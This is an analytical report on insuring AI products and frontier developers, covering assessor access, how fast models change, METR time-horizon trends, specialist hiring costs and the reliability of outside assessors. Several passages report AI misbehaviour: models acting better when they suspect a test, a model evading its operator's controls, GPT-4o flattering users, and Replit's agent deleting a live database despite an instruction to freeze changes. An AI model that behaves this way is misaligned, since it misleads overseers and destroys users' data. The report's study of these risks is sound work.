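Other industries have ways to share sensitive information. In takeovers, a "clean team" can study a rival's confidential records without taking part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Software can also let an assessor run tests without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

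An insurer may not need to see the sensitive material. It could ask an embedded assessor for a yes or no on whether the developer had fixed every serious weakness from the last review. The developer would reveal little to competitors or attackers, and the insurer wouldn't need an expert to interpret the answer. But the insurer would have to trust the assessor's judgement of which weaknesses were serious.

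If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. An insurer can do this by charging more or declining cover. It should still distinguish between a developer that won't show anyone its safety records and one that shows them to METR but not to insurers. In the second case, someone outside the company has at least looked for problems.

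### Limits that access doesn't remove

Even with white-box access, an assessor can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and explaining it may get harder. Brundage and colleagues expect AI systems to become more complex, for example with several models working together on problems whose solutions are hard to understand even for someone who can read the models' reasoning.

This weakens the case for the higher assurance levels. AAL-3 calls for comprehensive interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings), which may not give assessors the explanations they need. The other parts of AAL-3, such as tracking computing power and watching decisions as staff make them, don't depend on that research and could still reveal a lot about the company.

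An underwriter can price a model's common mistakes without knowing how the model works, because testers can count them. This doesn't work for catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Engineers can estimate the chance that a dam will fail, even if no dam like it ever has, because they understand how water pressure acts on concrete. Researchers don't understand frontier models well enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe this way.

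Models also sometimes suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research lists it among the main limitations of testing only a finished model, and reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects how models behave. One limitation given in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

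A model may behave better when its situation looks like a test. If it does, running more tests won't show how it behaves in normal use, and an insurer could badly underestimate the risk even after three million clean results.

Evaluation awareness probably matters less for the everyday mistakes that most AI policies cover. An agent that misreads invoices is likely to misread them during a test too, because the mistake isn't deliberate. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for the risks that make frontier developers hard to insure, such as a model deliberately evading its operator's controls.

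Embedded assessors can avoid part of the problem by studying records of a model's real work, as Apollo Research plans to do at OpenAI. Real work, such as fixing an engineer's code, gives the model less evidence that it is being tested. But if the model would misbehave only in a rare situation, months of records may not contain an example.

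## Whether an assessment stays valid for the length of a policy

An assessor can only examine the AI system as it is on the day of the test, but the insurer's price usually holds for a year. In that time the customer may rewrite an agent's instructions, connect it to a payment system and move it to a new model. Trout and colleagues expect a customer's risk to change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal. An assessment that was accurate in January may therefore no longer describe the system in use in June.

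### Changes by the customer and by the provider

Suppose that when a policy starts, a retailer's agent only answers questions about orders. In March the retailer lets it issue refunds of up to $50, and in June it raises the limit to $500. Each change takes an engineer a few minutes. The original test didn't cover refunds at all, and the insurer may not hear about the changes until the retailer renews or makes a claim.

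The model provider can also change the agent's behaviour without the customer doing anything. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Providers also retire or withdraw models. Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos-class models after releasing them in 2026, and any business that relied on one would have needed a replacement at short notice.

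Trout and colleagues report that most companies building on these models keep a backup model from another provider. This reduces the damage from an outage, but during one the agent runs on a model that the insurer's tester may never have tried.

| Change | Who makes it | How the insurer would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions, tools or permissions | Customer | From the customer, a new test or a claim |
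| Much heavier use | Customer | From the customer or its usage records |
| Switch to a backup model | Customer's software | From technical logs, if anyone checks them |
| Release or retirement of a model | Provider | From a public announcement |
| Adjustment to an existing model | Provider | From an announcement, if there is one, or from complaints |
| Better tools for attackers | Provider, indirectly | From the news |

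A provider's announcement that it will retire a model is useful to an insurer only if the insurer knows which of its customers use that model. Retirement can also make claims harder to settle. A claims adjuster may need to run the same request through the model again to find out whether the model or the customer's own software caused a mistake, and this could be impossible once the provider has retired the model.

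### How fast the models change

If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during an annual policy and about 1.7-fold between quarterly tests. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months, a slower trend that would mean growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

The exact growth rate is uncertain, but the uncertainty is probably too small for an annual assessment to stay valid all year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If a four-month doubling time were off by 10% in either direction, annual growth would be between about 6.6-fold and tenfold.

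These figures describe the best available models, so an agent that stays on one model doesn't improve eightfold during the year. It may still improve abruptly when its owner switches to a newer model.

Progress at Anthropic may have become faster still. In the November assessment that Anthropic heavily redacted, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this estimate is based on scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, a 12-month policy spans as much improvement as a 23-month policy would have before.

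The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which would make the equivalent policy about 17 months long. That may be a better guide for an insurer whose customers use several providers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The index doesn't measure task length, so this evidence doesn't justify halving the four-month doubling time.

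### Why task length is only a rough guide to risk

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures their difficulty, not how long an agent can safely work alone.

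A longer horizon could make an insured agent safer or more dangerous. Suppose that halving a task's length doubles the odds of success, and that an agent has a horizon of two hours, so it fails half of its two-hour tasks. If its horizon grows eightfold to 16 hours, its odds of success on a two-hour task become 8 to 1, and it fails only about 11% of them. It should therefore fail far less often if the customer keeps giving it the same work, but if the customer moves it to 16-hour tasks, it will fail half the time again, and each failure may ruin two days' work. The insurer therefore also needs to know what work the customer has assigned.

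Equal multiples also don't represent equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

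METR's update of November 20 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they did worse than people. An insurer covering an agent that gives financial advice therefore shouldn't assume the agent's advice has improved as fast as its coding.

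### Testing more often

The AIUC-1 standard already requires quarterly retesting, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine such tests with a full audit every year. They suggest two rounds of auditing, with time in between for the customer to fix problems. Customers who don't fix them would face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal.

They admit that this takes a lot of work, but expect early customers to accept it in return for the cover and the certificate. Whether customers do will depend on the size of the policy. If each round of tests costs $4,000, four rounds a year cost $16,000, which is about 89% of an $18,000 premium but only 8% of a $200,000 one.

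More frequent tests can also be less precise. Suppose an insurer can afford 10,000 test runs a year for one agent. If it runs them all in January and finds no serious failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If it runs 2,500 each quarter, a clean result gives it the same confidence only that the rate is below about 0.12%. If the agent has barely changed, the insurer can combine the four results, but it also had less need to retest.

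Even quarterly tests will miss two of every three versions if a customer changes its agent every month. And if a test in April reveals a serious problem, the threat of losing cover in January may be too weak to make the customer fix it, so the insurer needs a contract that lets it act sooner.

### Requiring customers to report changes

A policy can require the customer to tell the insurer about important changes. Other types of insurance already do this. A homeowner, for example, may have to report that a house will stand empty. It isn't clear how many AI policies include this requirement.

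It is hard to decide which changes customers should have to report. If 2,000 customers each report one change a week, the insurer receives 104,000 reports a year. At ten minutes each, reading them would keep about ten people busy full time. The insurer could ask only about new models, new uses and new powers, such as moving money or deleting records. This would be much less work, but it would miss one-line changes to an agent's instructions, which can also cause large losses.

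Customers can't report a provider's changes if they don't know about them. They may also forget to report their own changes and discover after a loss that they have no cover. Trout and colleagues describe a related problem in cyber insurance, where a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can lead to a disputed claim. They want insurers to pay claims only if customers maintain good practices, as defined by a standard that keeps pace with the technology. This would protect the insurer during the policy year, but the customer would have to keep up with a standard that might change every quarter.

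### Charging by use

Commercial motor insurers already collect data on how their customers drive. Trout and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They would base premiums on the number of requests an agent handles or the amount of text it processes, instead of the customer's size or revenue.

AI use can change greatly within a policy year. Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If a customer's use quadruples over the year at a constant percentage rate, its average use is about 2.2 times the starting level. An insurer that based the premium on the starting level would collect less than half of what it needed. Data from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's partners suggest that growth is often uneven, with a jump when a company moves from a trial to full use.

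Charging by use would correct this, and light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones, but the customer's bill would be less predictable. Use is also a crude measure of risk, since one mistaken payment can cost more than a thousand bad summaries. An update could also double the agent's failure rate without changing how much the customer uses it.

### Data from the model providers

Trout and colleagues want model providers to supply data feeds, which could reveal some of these changes as they happen. They expect a first stage of frequent auditing to come before the feeds, which are still a proposal.

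Besides the model version and filter settings, a provider could report how often an agent takes high-impact actions, such as running code or making payments, and whether it stops for human approval when it should. The provider could also report which broad categories the agent's answers fall into, without revealing any conversation. If a customer-support agent began to give financial advice, the insurer could see the change and ask about it before anyone made a claim.

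The customer would have to agree to share this information, and someone would have to build the system. A provider sees only part of what an agent does if the agent uses several companies' models, and sees nothing of an agent that runs on the customer's own computers. Some signals would be hard to interpret. For example, a rise in blocked requests might mean that attackers had found the agent, or that the provider had made its filter stricter. The provider would also have little reason to volunteer evidence that its update had caused losses.

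### Whether speed makes expertise worthless

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument about changing risks leads to the pessimistic conclusion that whatever an insurer learns this year will be out of date when the customer renews. The statistics partly support this. In the earlier example, an insurer needed about 2,300 customers in each of two groups for a year to tell whether good test scores predicted fewer claims. If the systems change so much that only four months of claims are comparable, it would need about 6,900 in each group.

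Trout and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same pace of change. If private claims data go out of date within months, an established insurer can't rely on them to keep competitors out, and a newcomer with better tests could price more accurately than a large insurer with more claims history. This conclusion suits the lead author's employer, a young company whose underwriting depends on testing, but the argument about data is still reasonable. Large insurers would, however, keep their capital and broker relationships.

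The shared incident database that the paper recommends has the same problem, because pooled data would go out of date just as quickly. But pooling would let insurers gather enough cases to learn something before that happened, which few could do alone.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. An agent's hallucination rate may be useless once its model changes, while lessons about permissions should last much longer. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after a user told it to freeze all changes. An underwriter who learned from this to ask which agents can delete live data would still find the question useful several models later. Estimates of what a data breach or a lawsuit costs should also stay useful.

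Trout and colleagues point out that companies rebuild much of their AI technology every few months, so a hidden defect has less time to cause losses than a toxic material that stays in buildings for decades. Trout adds that insurers can adjust their prices and requirements as they become more confident about a risk, which is an advantage when a technology changes this fast.

For ordinary AI products, then, speed probably favours whoever tests best. Automation won't necessarily remove that advantage soon, because people still seem to be needed to design good new tests, even if software can repeat existing ones. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

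Speed is a more serious problem at the frontier, where even the best testers struggle to keep up. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It had published no figure for some major models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D capabilities are getting harder to measure. An insurer can retest a retailer's agent every quarter with fresh conversations, but to retest a frontier developer's models it would need a supply of tests that the newest model can't already pass.

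## Whether insurers can hire and keep the people

Insurers need people to write those tests, run them and turn the results into a price, and they have to compete with AI companies to hire them. For ordinary AI products, insurers can probably divide the work among people with different skills. Finding people to assess frontier developers is much harder, even for an insurer with plenty of money.

### Skills that rarely come in one person

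An insurer needs at least five kinds of expertise to cover an AI agent. An evaluator designs realistic tasks and measures how often the agent fails. A security tester tries to make it misbehave. An actuary turns the failure rate into a premium, a wording specialist decides what the policy covers, and after a loss, a claims adjuster works out what happened.

Even an AI evaluator's job requires a broad range of skills. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists research judgement, fast execution and software engineering, but no knowledge of insurance, and says applicants may not have all of the skills listed.

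The five jobs also depend on each other. Many policies have an aggregation clause, which defines when several losses count as one. Suppose an insurer pays at most $1 million per loss, and a faulty dataset causes an AI agent to give 40 clients bad advice that costs each of them $100,000. The insurer owes $1 million if this counts as one loss and $4 million if it counts as 40. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies could specify whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss. A lawyer can write that clause, but may need an engineer to judge whether anyone could trace the hallucinations to the dataset.

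Only the evaluator and the security tester ever need deep knowledge of frontier models, and even they don't need it when the customer is a retailer with a customer-service agent. Anthropic's job posting *Applied AI, Research Engineer* (2026) gives a rough idea of who could assess such a retailer. The job includes building evaluations and testing what new models can do for businesses. Anthropic looks for six or more years in software engineering, product management or similar work, and experience building with language models. Many people outside the AI companies must fit that description by now.

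An insurer covering a frontier developer needs people with rarer expertise. METR's job advertisement describes three lines of research: what models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and whether a model capable of catastrophic harm would be likely to cause it. The last question particularly matters to an underwriter because it affects how often claims might arise. But METR was still looking for someone to lead that work, and described its aim as developing the science. So even the best researchers an insurer could hire would still be working out how to answer that question.

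### What the people cost

The median American underwriter earned $81,370 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters*. AI developers and evaluators offer several times as much. The table compares official median pay with the pay in METR's and Anthropic's advertisements and in four other advertisements: Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, AIUC's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* and Munich Re's *Data Scientist, AI*. The Munich Re figure comes from a job board and may be the board's own estimate.

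| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Claims adjuster, US median | $78,020 |
| Underwriter, US median | $81,370 |
| Data scientist, Munich Re | $90,000–$120,000 |
| Actuary, US median | $130,000 |
| Technical staff, UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 for most offers |
| Researcher, AIUC | $200,000–$500,000, plus equity |
| Researcher, METR | $250,000–$450,000, or more for exceptional people |
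| Applied research engineer, Anthropic | $300,000–$400,000 |
| Frontier red team engineer, Anthropic | $320,000–$850,000 |

A specialist on $400,000 would earn almost five times as much as the median underwriter, and probably more than many of the managers they reported to. An insurer may find that hard to justify to the rest of its staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Actuaries* puts the 90th percentile of actuaries' pay at $206,430 in 2024, which is about half the specialist's pay and below METR's minimum.

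Salaries also understate the gap, because AI companies pay partly in stock. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's average compensation cost was $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. A few very large packages could raise that average a lot, and the accounting cost may differ from what an employee would need to be paid to leave. But an insurer recruiting from Anthropic should expect candidates to compare its offer with their stock as well as their salary.

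Some experts accept much less money to do work they consider important. The AI Security Institute's top salary of £145,000 is well below METR's minimum, even with a pension contribution of about £21,600. The institute does offer access to unreleased models and direct influence on government. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies, but as a non-profit it can't offer stock. An insurer could appeal to the same motive, but it would have to convince researchers that pricing insurance policies makes AI safer, and it usually can't offer access to unreleased models.

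High pay doesn't guarantee that people stay, either. Kabir writes that one researcher left Meta after a year, despite a recruitment package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Such a departure would hurt an insurer more than it hurt Meta. If two people leave a team of six, the insurer loses a third of its capacity, and perhaps the only person who understood how a particular test worked.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of people who evaluate frontier models for a living. The teams in the news are small. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. By comparison, the United States has about 125,600 underwriters and 33,600 actuaries. If each of the 60 or so American insurers that had adopted AI exclusions wanted a team of six instead, they would need about 360 specialists. They could probably find that many engineers to assess ordinary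 AI products, but probably not that many frontier evaluators.

### Where the existing teams came from

AIUC recruited from AI companies and evaluators. Its founders are Rune Kvist, the chief executive, who was a product lead at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, who has been chief operating officer of METR and a partner in McKinsey's insurance practice (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*). These were commercial and managerial jobs, so the founders' main advantage may be that they know both industries and the people in them. AIUC has to hire for technical depth, and it says its staff have come from Anthropic, METR and AI companies such as Perplexity.

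AIUC doesn't yet need premiums to pay these people, because it has investors. Six researchers in the middle of its pay range would cost $2.1 million a year, so the $15 million it raised in its first round could pay them for about seven years if it spent the money on nothing else. It can also offer equity, which it calls a significant part of total pay. An established carrier's shares are unlikely to multiply in value even if its AI business does well, so its equity is less attractive to an ambitious researcher.

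Munich Re instead employs researchers in-house. According to a recent job advertisement, a research scientist on its AI underwriting team visits customers' data science teams, judges how well they built their systems, and estimates how often predictions will fall short or a generative model will hallucinate. The scientist also builds relationships with research institutions and contributes to academic publications, which should make the job more attractive to people who might otherwise stay at a university.

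An older Munich Re advertisement for a senior underwriter in London describes "deal teams" in which underwriters and research scientists measure and insure a risk together. The underwriter deals with brokers and risk managers and structures the cover. Splitting the work this way seems the most practical answer to the shortage of people who have every skill. Another Munich Re advertisement, *Underwriter Insure AI (m/f/d)*, was for an underwriter to focus on liability.

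Armilla already had technical staff when it began selling insurance, because it had spent several years testing models. Lloyd's puts Armilla's workforce at between 11 and 100 people, and even the upper figure includes everyone from engineers to salespeople.

Many insurers are also hiring AI specialists to improve their own operations. In March 2026 Markel International appointed Maureen Tomlinson as its first head of AI (Araullo 2026, *Markel International names first-ever head of AI*). Her team will promote the use of AI across the insurer's five businesses, so the appointment is little evidence of whether Markel can judge a customer's AI. But it could help indirectly. Munich Re's data scientists, for example, need experience of testing and validating machine learning models, and someone who has seen an insurer's own claims software fail would have useful questions for a customer. An insurer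 could lend such people to its underwriters for a few days a month without recruiting anyone.

### A budget for six specialists

Six specialists at $400,000 each, a salary within the ranges that METR, AIUC and Anthropic advertise, would cost an insurer $2.4 million a year. If the insurer spends 5% of its premiums on technical assessment, it would need $48 million in annual premiums to pay them.

The answer depends heavily on whom the insurer hires and how much it will spend. The table includes a mixed team of two evaluators at $350,000, two data scientists at $105,000, an actuary and a claims adjuster. The last column uses 30%, roughly what the best early cyber insurers reportedly spent on helping customers avoid losses. The figures exclude computing, benefits and recruitment.

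| Team of six | Annual pay | Premium needed at 5% | Premium needed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists at $105,000 | $630,000 | $12.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Mixed team | $1.1 million | $22 million | $3.7 million |
| Specialists at $400,000 | $2.4 million | $48 million | $8 million |
| Specialists at Anthropic's average cost | $7.7 million | $154 million | $26 million |

Nobody seems to publish the total premium for dedicated AI cover. Proeve, the former cyber insurance executive, calls it immaterial, and the chief executive of Testudo described generative AI cover to S&P Global as a "fairly unique niche". Few of the specialist sellers are therefore likely to collect $48 million from AI cover yet. But a large insurer that collects $500 million a year in cyber premiums would spend about 0.5% of that on the six specialists. It could afford them today if it saw AI as a threat to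 its existing cyber policies instead of as a separate product that has to cover its own costs.

But six people may be far too few. If the $48 million comes from customers who pay $50,000 each, the insurer has 960 of them. Six specialists who each work 230 days a year can give each customer about 1.4 days a year. If they test quarterly, each test gets roughly a third of a day, including the time to understand what the agent does. Trout and colleagues describe thorough AI underwriting as "very hands-on" and don't expect it to scale in its present form.

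By the same calculation, salaries would not be the obstacle to insuring frontier developers. Trout roughly priced a $200 million catastrophe policy at $12–20 million a year, so four such customers would bring in at least $48 million a year, and the team could spend 345 days on each. The insurer would still have to find six people with the right knowledge, persuade the developers to give them access, and hold enough capital for a claim that could use up four years of premiums from all four customers.

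### Sharing a team

Insurers can spread the cost by sharing specialists, as Mosaic does when it uses Munich Re's method. If 20 carriers shared a team of six through a reinsurer or a managing general agent, each would pay $120,000 a year, which is less than the median actuary's salary. The team would also see many more AI systems than it would at any one carrier. A specialist may also prefer working with five others to being the only one at an insurance company.

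Sharing doesn't add assessment time, however. If the 20 carriers have 960 customers between them, each customer still gets 1.4 days. Sharing works best for knowledge that applies to many policies, such as how a widely used model fails or which defences against prompt injection work.

Sharing a team also means that carriers share its mistakes. If the team wrongly decides that a filter is reliable, 20 carriers will give discounts for it and may all face claims when an attacker defeats it. Each carrier therefore needs at least one person who can question the team's conclusions. That person would have to notice, for instance, that the team had tested an agent only in English when half its users write in Spanish, but wouldn't need to be able to build the tests.

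Expertise for handling claims is easier to share, because an insurer needs technical help only after something has gone wrong. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers approve a panel of specialist firms before an incident and require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also want insurers to train claims adjusters to understand AI. An adjuster with some training could distinguish a claim that needs the panel from an ordinary refund dispute.

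### Retraining the underwriters

Cyber underwriters are the obvious people to retrain because they already know about access controls, logs and incident response, which cover a good part of what an insurer should ask about an AI agent. If an insurer sends 20 underwriters on a two-week course, their time costs about $63,000 at the median salary, which is less than two months' pay for one of the specialists. The teacher's fee is extra.

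New underwriters usually work under supervision for up to 12 months, so an insurer could also add AI to the training it already gives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 6,800 openings for underwriters a year over the next decade, though it expects total employment to fall by 4% as software takes over simple applications. Some underwriters who lose routine work to software might move to AI risks, where little of the work is routine yet.

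Actuaries take much longer to train. The bureau says it can take up to seven years to earn the first professional certification, and several more to become a fellow. Training that began in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, is still useful because the mathematics of rare events and correlated losses hasn't changed. An actuary can also learn what a failure rate means without learning to measure one.

The examples of AI training for working insurers are far shorter, such as Munich Re's talk to actuaries and the two-hour seminar for Lloyd's underwriters that Urosevic describes. James Bullock-Webster, the broker behind the seminar, says insurance and technology "speak completely different languages". Two hours with a developer can help with the vocabulary, and in a few weeks an underwriter could probably learn to read a test report and ask for missing evidence.

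Judging whether the test was any good would take much more. METR wants researchers who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations". An example might be a test whose thousand tasks are variations on fifty. People mostly learn to notice such things by running experiments. Retraining underwriters therefore won't replace specialists, but it is a good way to get more out of each one, since underwriters can handle the simple cases and pass on the others.

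### AI agents as assessors

Trout and colleagues suggest using AI agents to help underwrite AI. An agent could read a customer's documents, compare the permissions they describe with the software's actual settings, run thousands of test conversations and draft a report. AIUC already uses AI models to judge test results, and its advertisement lists better judges among the product improvements it wants. It calls attackers that adapt to their target, and collections of attacks that expand themselves, "moonshots".

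AI agents could let insurers afford to assess much smaller customers. At $400,000 a year, a specialist costs about $1,740 per working day, so a five-day assessment costs $8,700. An insurer that spends 5% of its premium on assessment can afford that only for customers who pay at least $174,000 a year. If an AI agent cuts the specialist's part to half a day, the cost falls to $870 and the minimum premium to about $17,400, excluding computing. On that basis, the retailer with an $18,000 premium would qualify.

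That half day has to go on checking the agent's work, which is hard. Suppose an AI judge reads 100,000 test conversations, 100 of which contain a serious failure. It finds 90 of the failures and wrongly flags 500 harmless conversations. At three minutes each, people would need about 30 hours to read the 590 flagged conversations, which is already much more than half a day. They still wouldn't see the 10 failures the judge missed among more than 99,000 other conversations. A random sample of 1,000 of those would probably contain none of the 10, and might make the checkers too confident in the judge.

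A better check is to plant failures that people have already identified. If the checkers hide 200 of them among the conversations and the judge finds 180, they can estimate that it catches about 90% of such failures, give or take four percentage points. The insurer can then adjust the measured failure rate upwards. It can also reuse the planted failures for many customers with similar agents, which spreads the 30 or more hours of work across them. But people can plant only the kinds of failure they know about, so this check won't reveal whether the judge misses other kinds.

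The judge may also share the faults of the agent it is judging. Three companies supply most of the models that businesses use, so an insurer could easily end up with a judge and an agent built on the same model. If that model is wrong about a point of tax law, the agent may give a customer the wrong advice and the judge may mark it as correct. Using a judge from another provider should help, though models trained on similar material may still share some errors.

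Underwriters have relied on software for years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says they typically follow automated recommendations for car insurance but do more of their own analysis for complex policies. Car insurers find out quickly when their software is wrong, because thousands of claims come in every month. An AI insurer with few claims can't catch errors this way, so for now it depends on people who can tell whether a convincing assessment is sound.

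AI tools should therefore reduce the number of specialists an insurer needs for ordinary products, but those specialists will have to know just as much. The tools help less with frontier developers, because assessing them requires inventing tests for abilities and behaviour that nobody has measured before. An insurer that wants to cover a frontier developer will probably still have to compete with METR, the AI Security Institute and the developer itself for the few people who can do this.

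## Whether outside assessors can be relied on

An insurer without its own specialists can pay an outside firm to test a customer's AI agent, but then it has to judge whether the firm does reliable work. The firm's report may not help, because a careful tester and a careless one can both write that they found no serious faults.

Suppose one in five AI agents has a serious fault, and that a thorough assessor catches 90% of these faults while a careless one catches half. An agent certified by the thorough assessor still has about a 2% chance of a hidden fault, compared with about 11% for one certified by the careless assessor. An insurer should charge very different premiums for the two, but it will learn only slowly from claims which assessor is careless. If a faulty agent has a one-in-ten chance of causing a claim each year, 100 agents certified by the thorough assessor should produce about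 one claim every four years, and 100 certified by the careless assessor about one a year.

### Many firms, little accreditation

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. Independent firms that assess other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of this market, so an insurer has fewer to choose from. An earlier government analysis identified about 161 assurance firms based in the UK.

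The government considers the quality of outside assessors' work unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. In September 2025, none of the organisations issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance had accreditation from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. That doesn't show how many assurance firms had accreditation for other work.

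The government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods and accrediting firms. It decided to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a method could imply that experts agree on best practice when they don't. It can also be slow. Certification under a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average. In June 2026 a consortium led by BCS, the British professional body for IT, began a year's work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

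Accreditation has moved faster for certifying companies against ISO 42001, the AI management standard. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that UKAS had accredited BSI, the British standards body, by November 2025. LRQA and ISOQAR now have the same accreditation, and UKAS has finished its pilot and is taking further applications. In August 2026, UKAS also accredited PECB to certify individual auditors (PECB, 2026).

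An insurer can take an accredited ISO 42001 certificate as decent evidence of how a company manages AI. But UKAS has checked only that the certifier can audit a management system, which takes different skills from breaking into an AI agent. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to build accreditation programmes for AI auditors. Until such programmes exist, AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard, AIUC-1. The first auditor it accredited was Schellman, which also has American accreditation to certify companies against ISO 42001.

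An accreditation body also needs examiners who can recognise poor testing. It can probably find them for ordinary AI products, but the few people qualified to examine evaluators of frontier models, such as METR or Apollo Research, mostly work for evaluators or developers already.

### Testing the testers

An insurer can estimate how many faults an outside firm missed by having a second firm repeat some of its tests and comparing the results. Say both firms test the same 50 agents. The first finds 40 serious faults and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The first firm caught 20 of the 30 faults that the second found, or two-thirds. If the two firms' findings are independent, the first firm's 40 faults are also about two-thirds of the total, which is therefore about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). Between them the firms found 50 different faults, so they probably both missed about 10.

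A generalist can do this calculation, though somebody with technical knowledge has to decide which findings describe the same fault. Both firms also have to test the same version, before the customer fixes anything. If the firms use similar methods, they will tend to find and miss the same faults, so the first firm will look better than it is.

If a second assessor finds a fault that the first missed, the first wasn't necessarily careless. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the host, Nathan Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, describes a study in which skilled human attackers eventually got past every defence. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says there is no neat rule for when to stop testing, and that the answer depends on how much assurance the market will pay for. A certificate therefore partly reflects the testing budget, so an insurer comparing two assessors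 should ask how many hours each spent and how many attempts each made.

When a test's methods are published, outside experts can criticise them, which helps every insurer that relies on the test. The exact test cases should probably stay private, since a customer could otherwise prepare its agent for them. AIUC publishes its requirements, and cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser found a gap in them. He points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the customer decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A company could certify a simple help-desk agent and then buy cover for one that issues refunds.

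An underwriter can catch gaps in what an audit covered without technical help. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data were included, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser also recommends looking closely at the sections on safety and society, where a company can meet some requirements with documents alone.

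Neither method works as well for frontier developers. The developer has to give the second firm access, and may refuse. OpenAI has chosen four embedded assessors, but they are studying different things, so an insurer can't check one's findings against another's.

### Who pays the assessor

Customers usually pay for assessments of ordinary AI products. Kvist confirmed to Labenz that AIUC's certification costs roughly five or six figures a year, depending on the product.

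The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". These outside assessors would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot with up to five such organisations. CSIS also wants governments to license them.

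The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these plans the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. This conflict of interest could be worse than in markets for ordinary products because there are so few frontier developers. A verifier with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves. The government could revoke a lax verifier's licence, but its officials would first have to recognise that the verifier was lax, and they would face the same expertise gap as insurers.

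| Who pays | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | AIUC-1 certification | The customer can choose an easier assessor |
| The insurer | Early boiler inspections | Rivals use the findings without paying |
| The frontier developer | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | The assessor depends on a handful of clients |
| A public body | UK AI Security Institute | It may not study what insurers need to know |
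| Donors | AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier AI | Donors may have a stake in the findings |

Public money removes the commercial pressure, but the British government says its AI Security Institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, so an insurer can't expect it to test a retailer's customer-service agent. Donations can create conflicts of interest too. Fortune (2026) lists AIUC among AVERI's funders, along with current and former employees of frontier AI companies. This isn't a serious conflict now, because AVERI doesn't certify AIUC's customers, but it would become one if AVERI helped decide who could accredit AI auditors.

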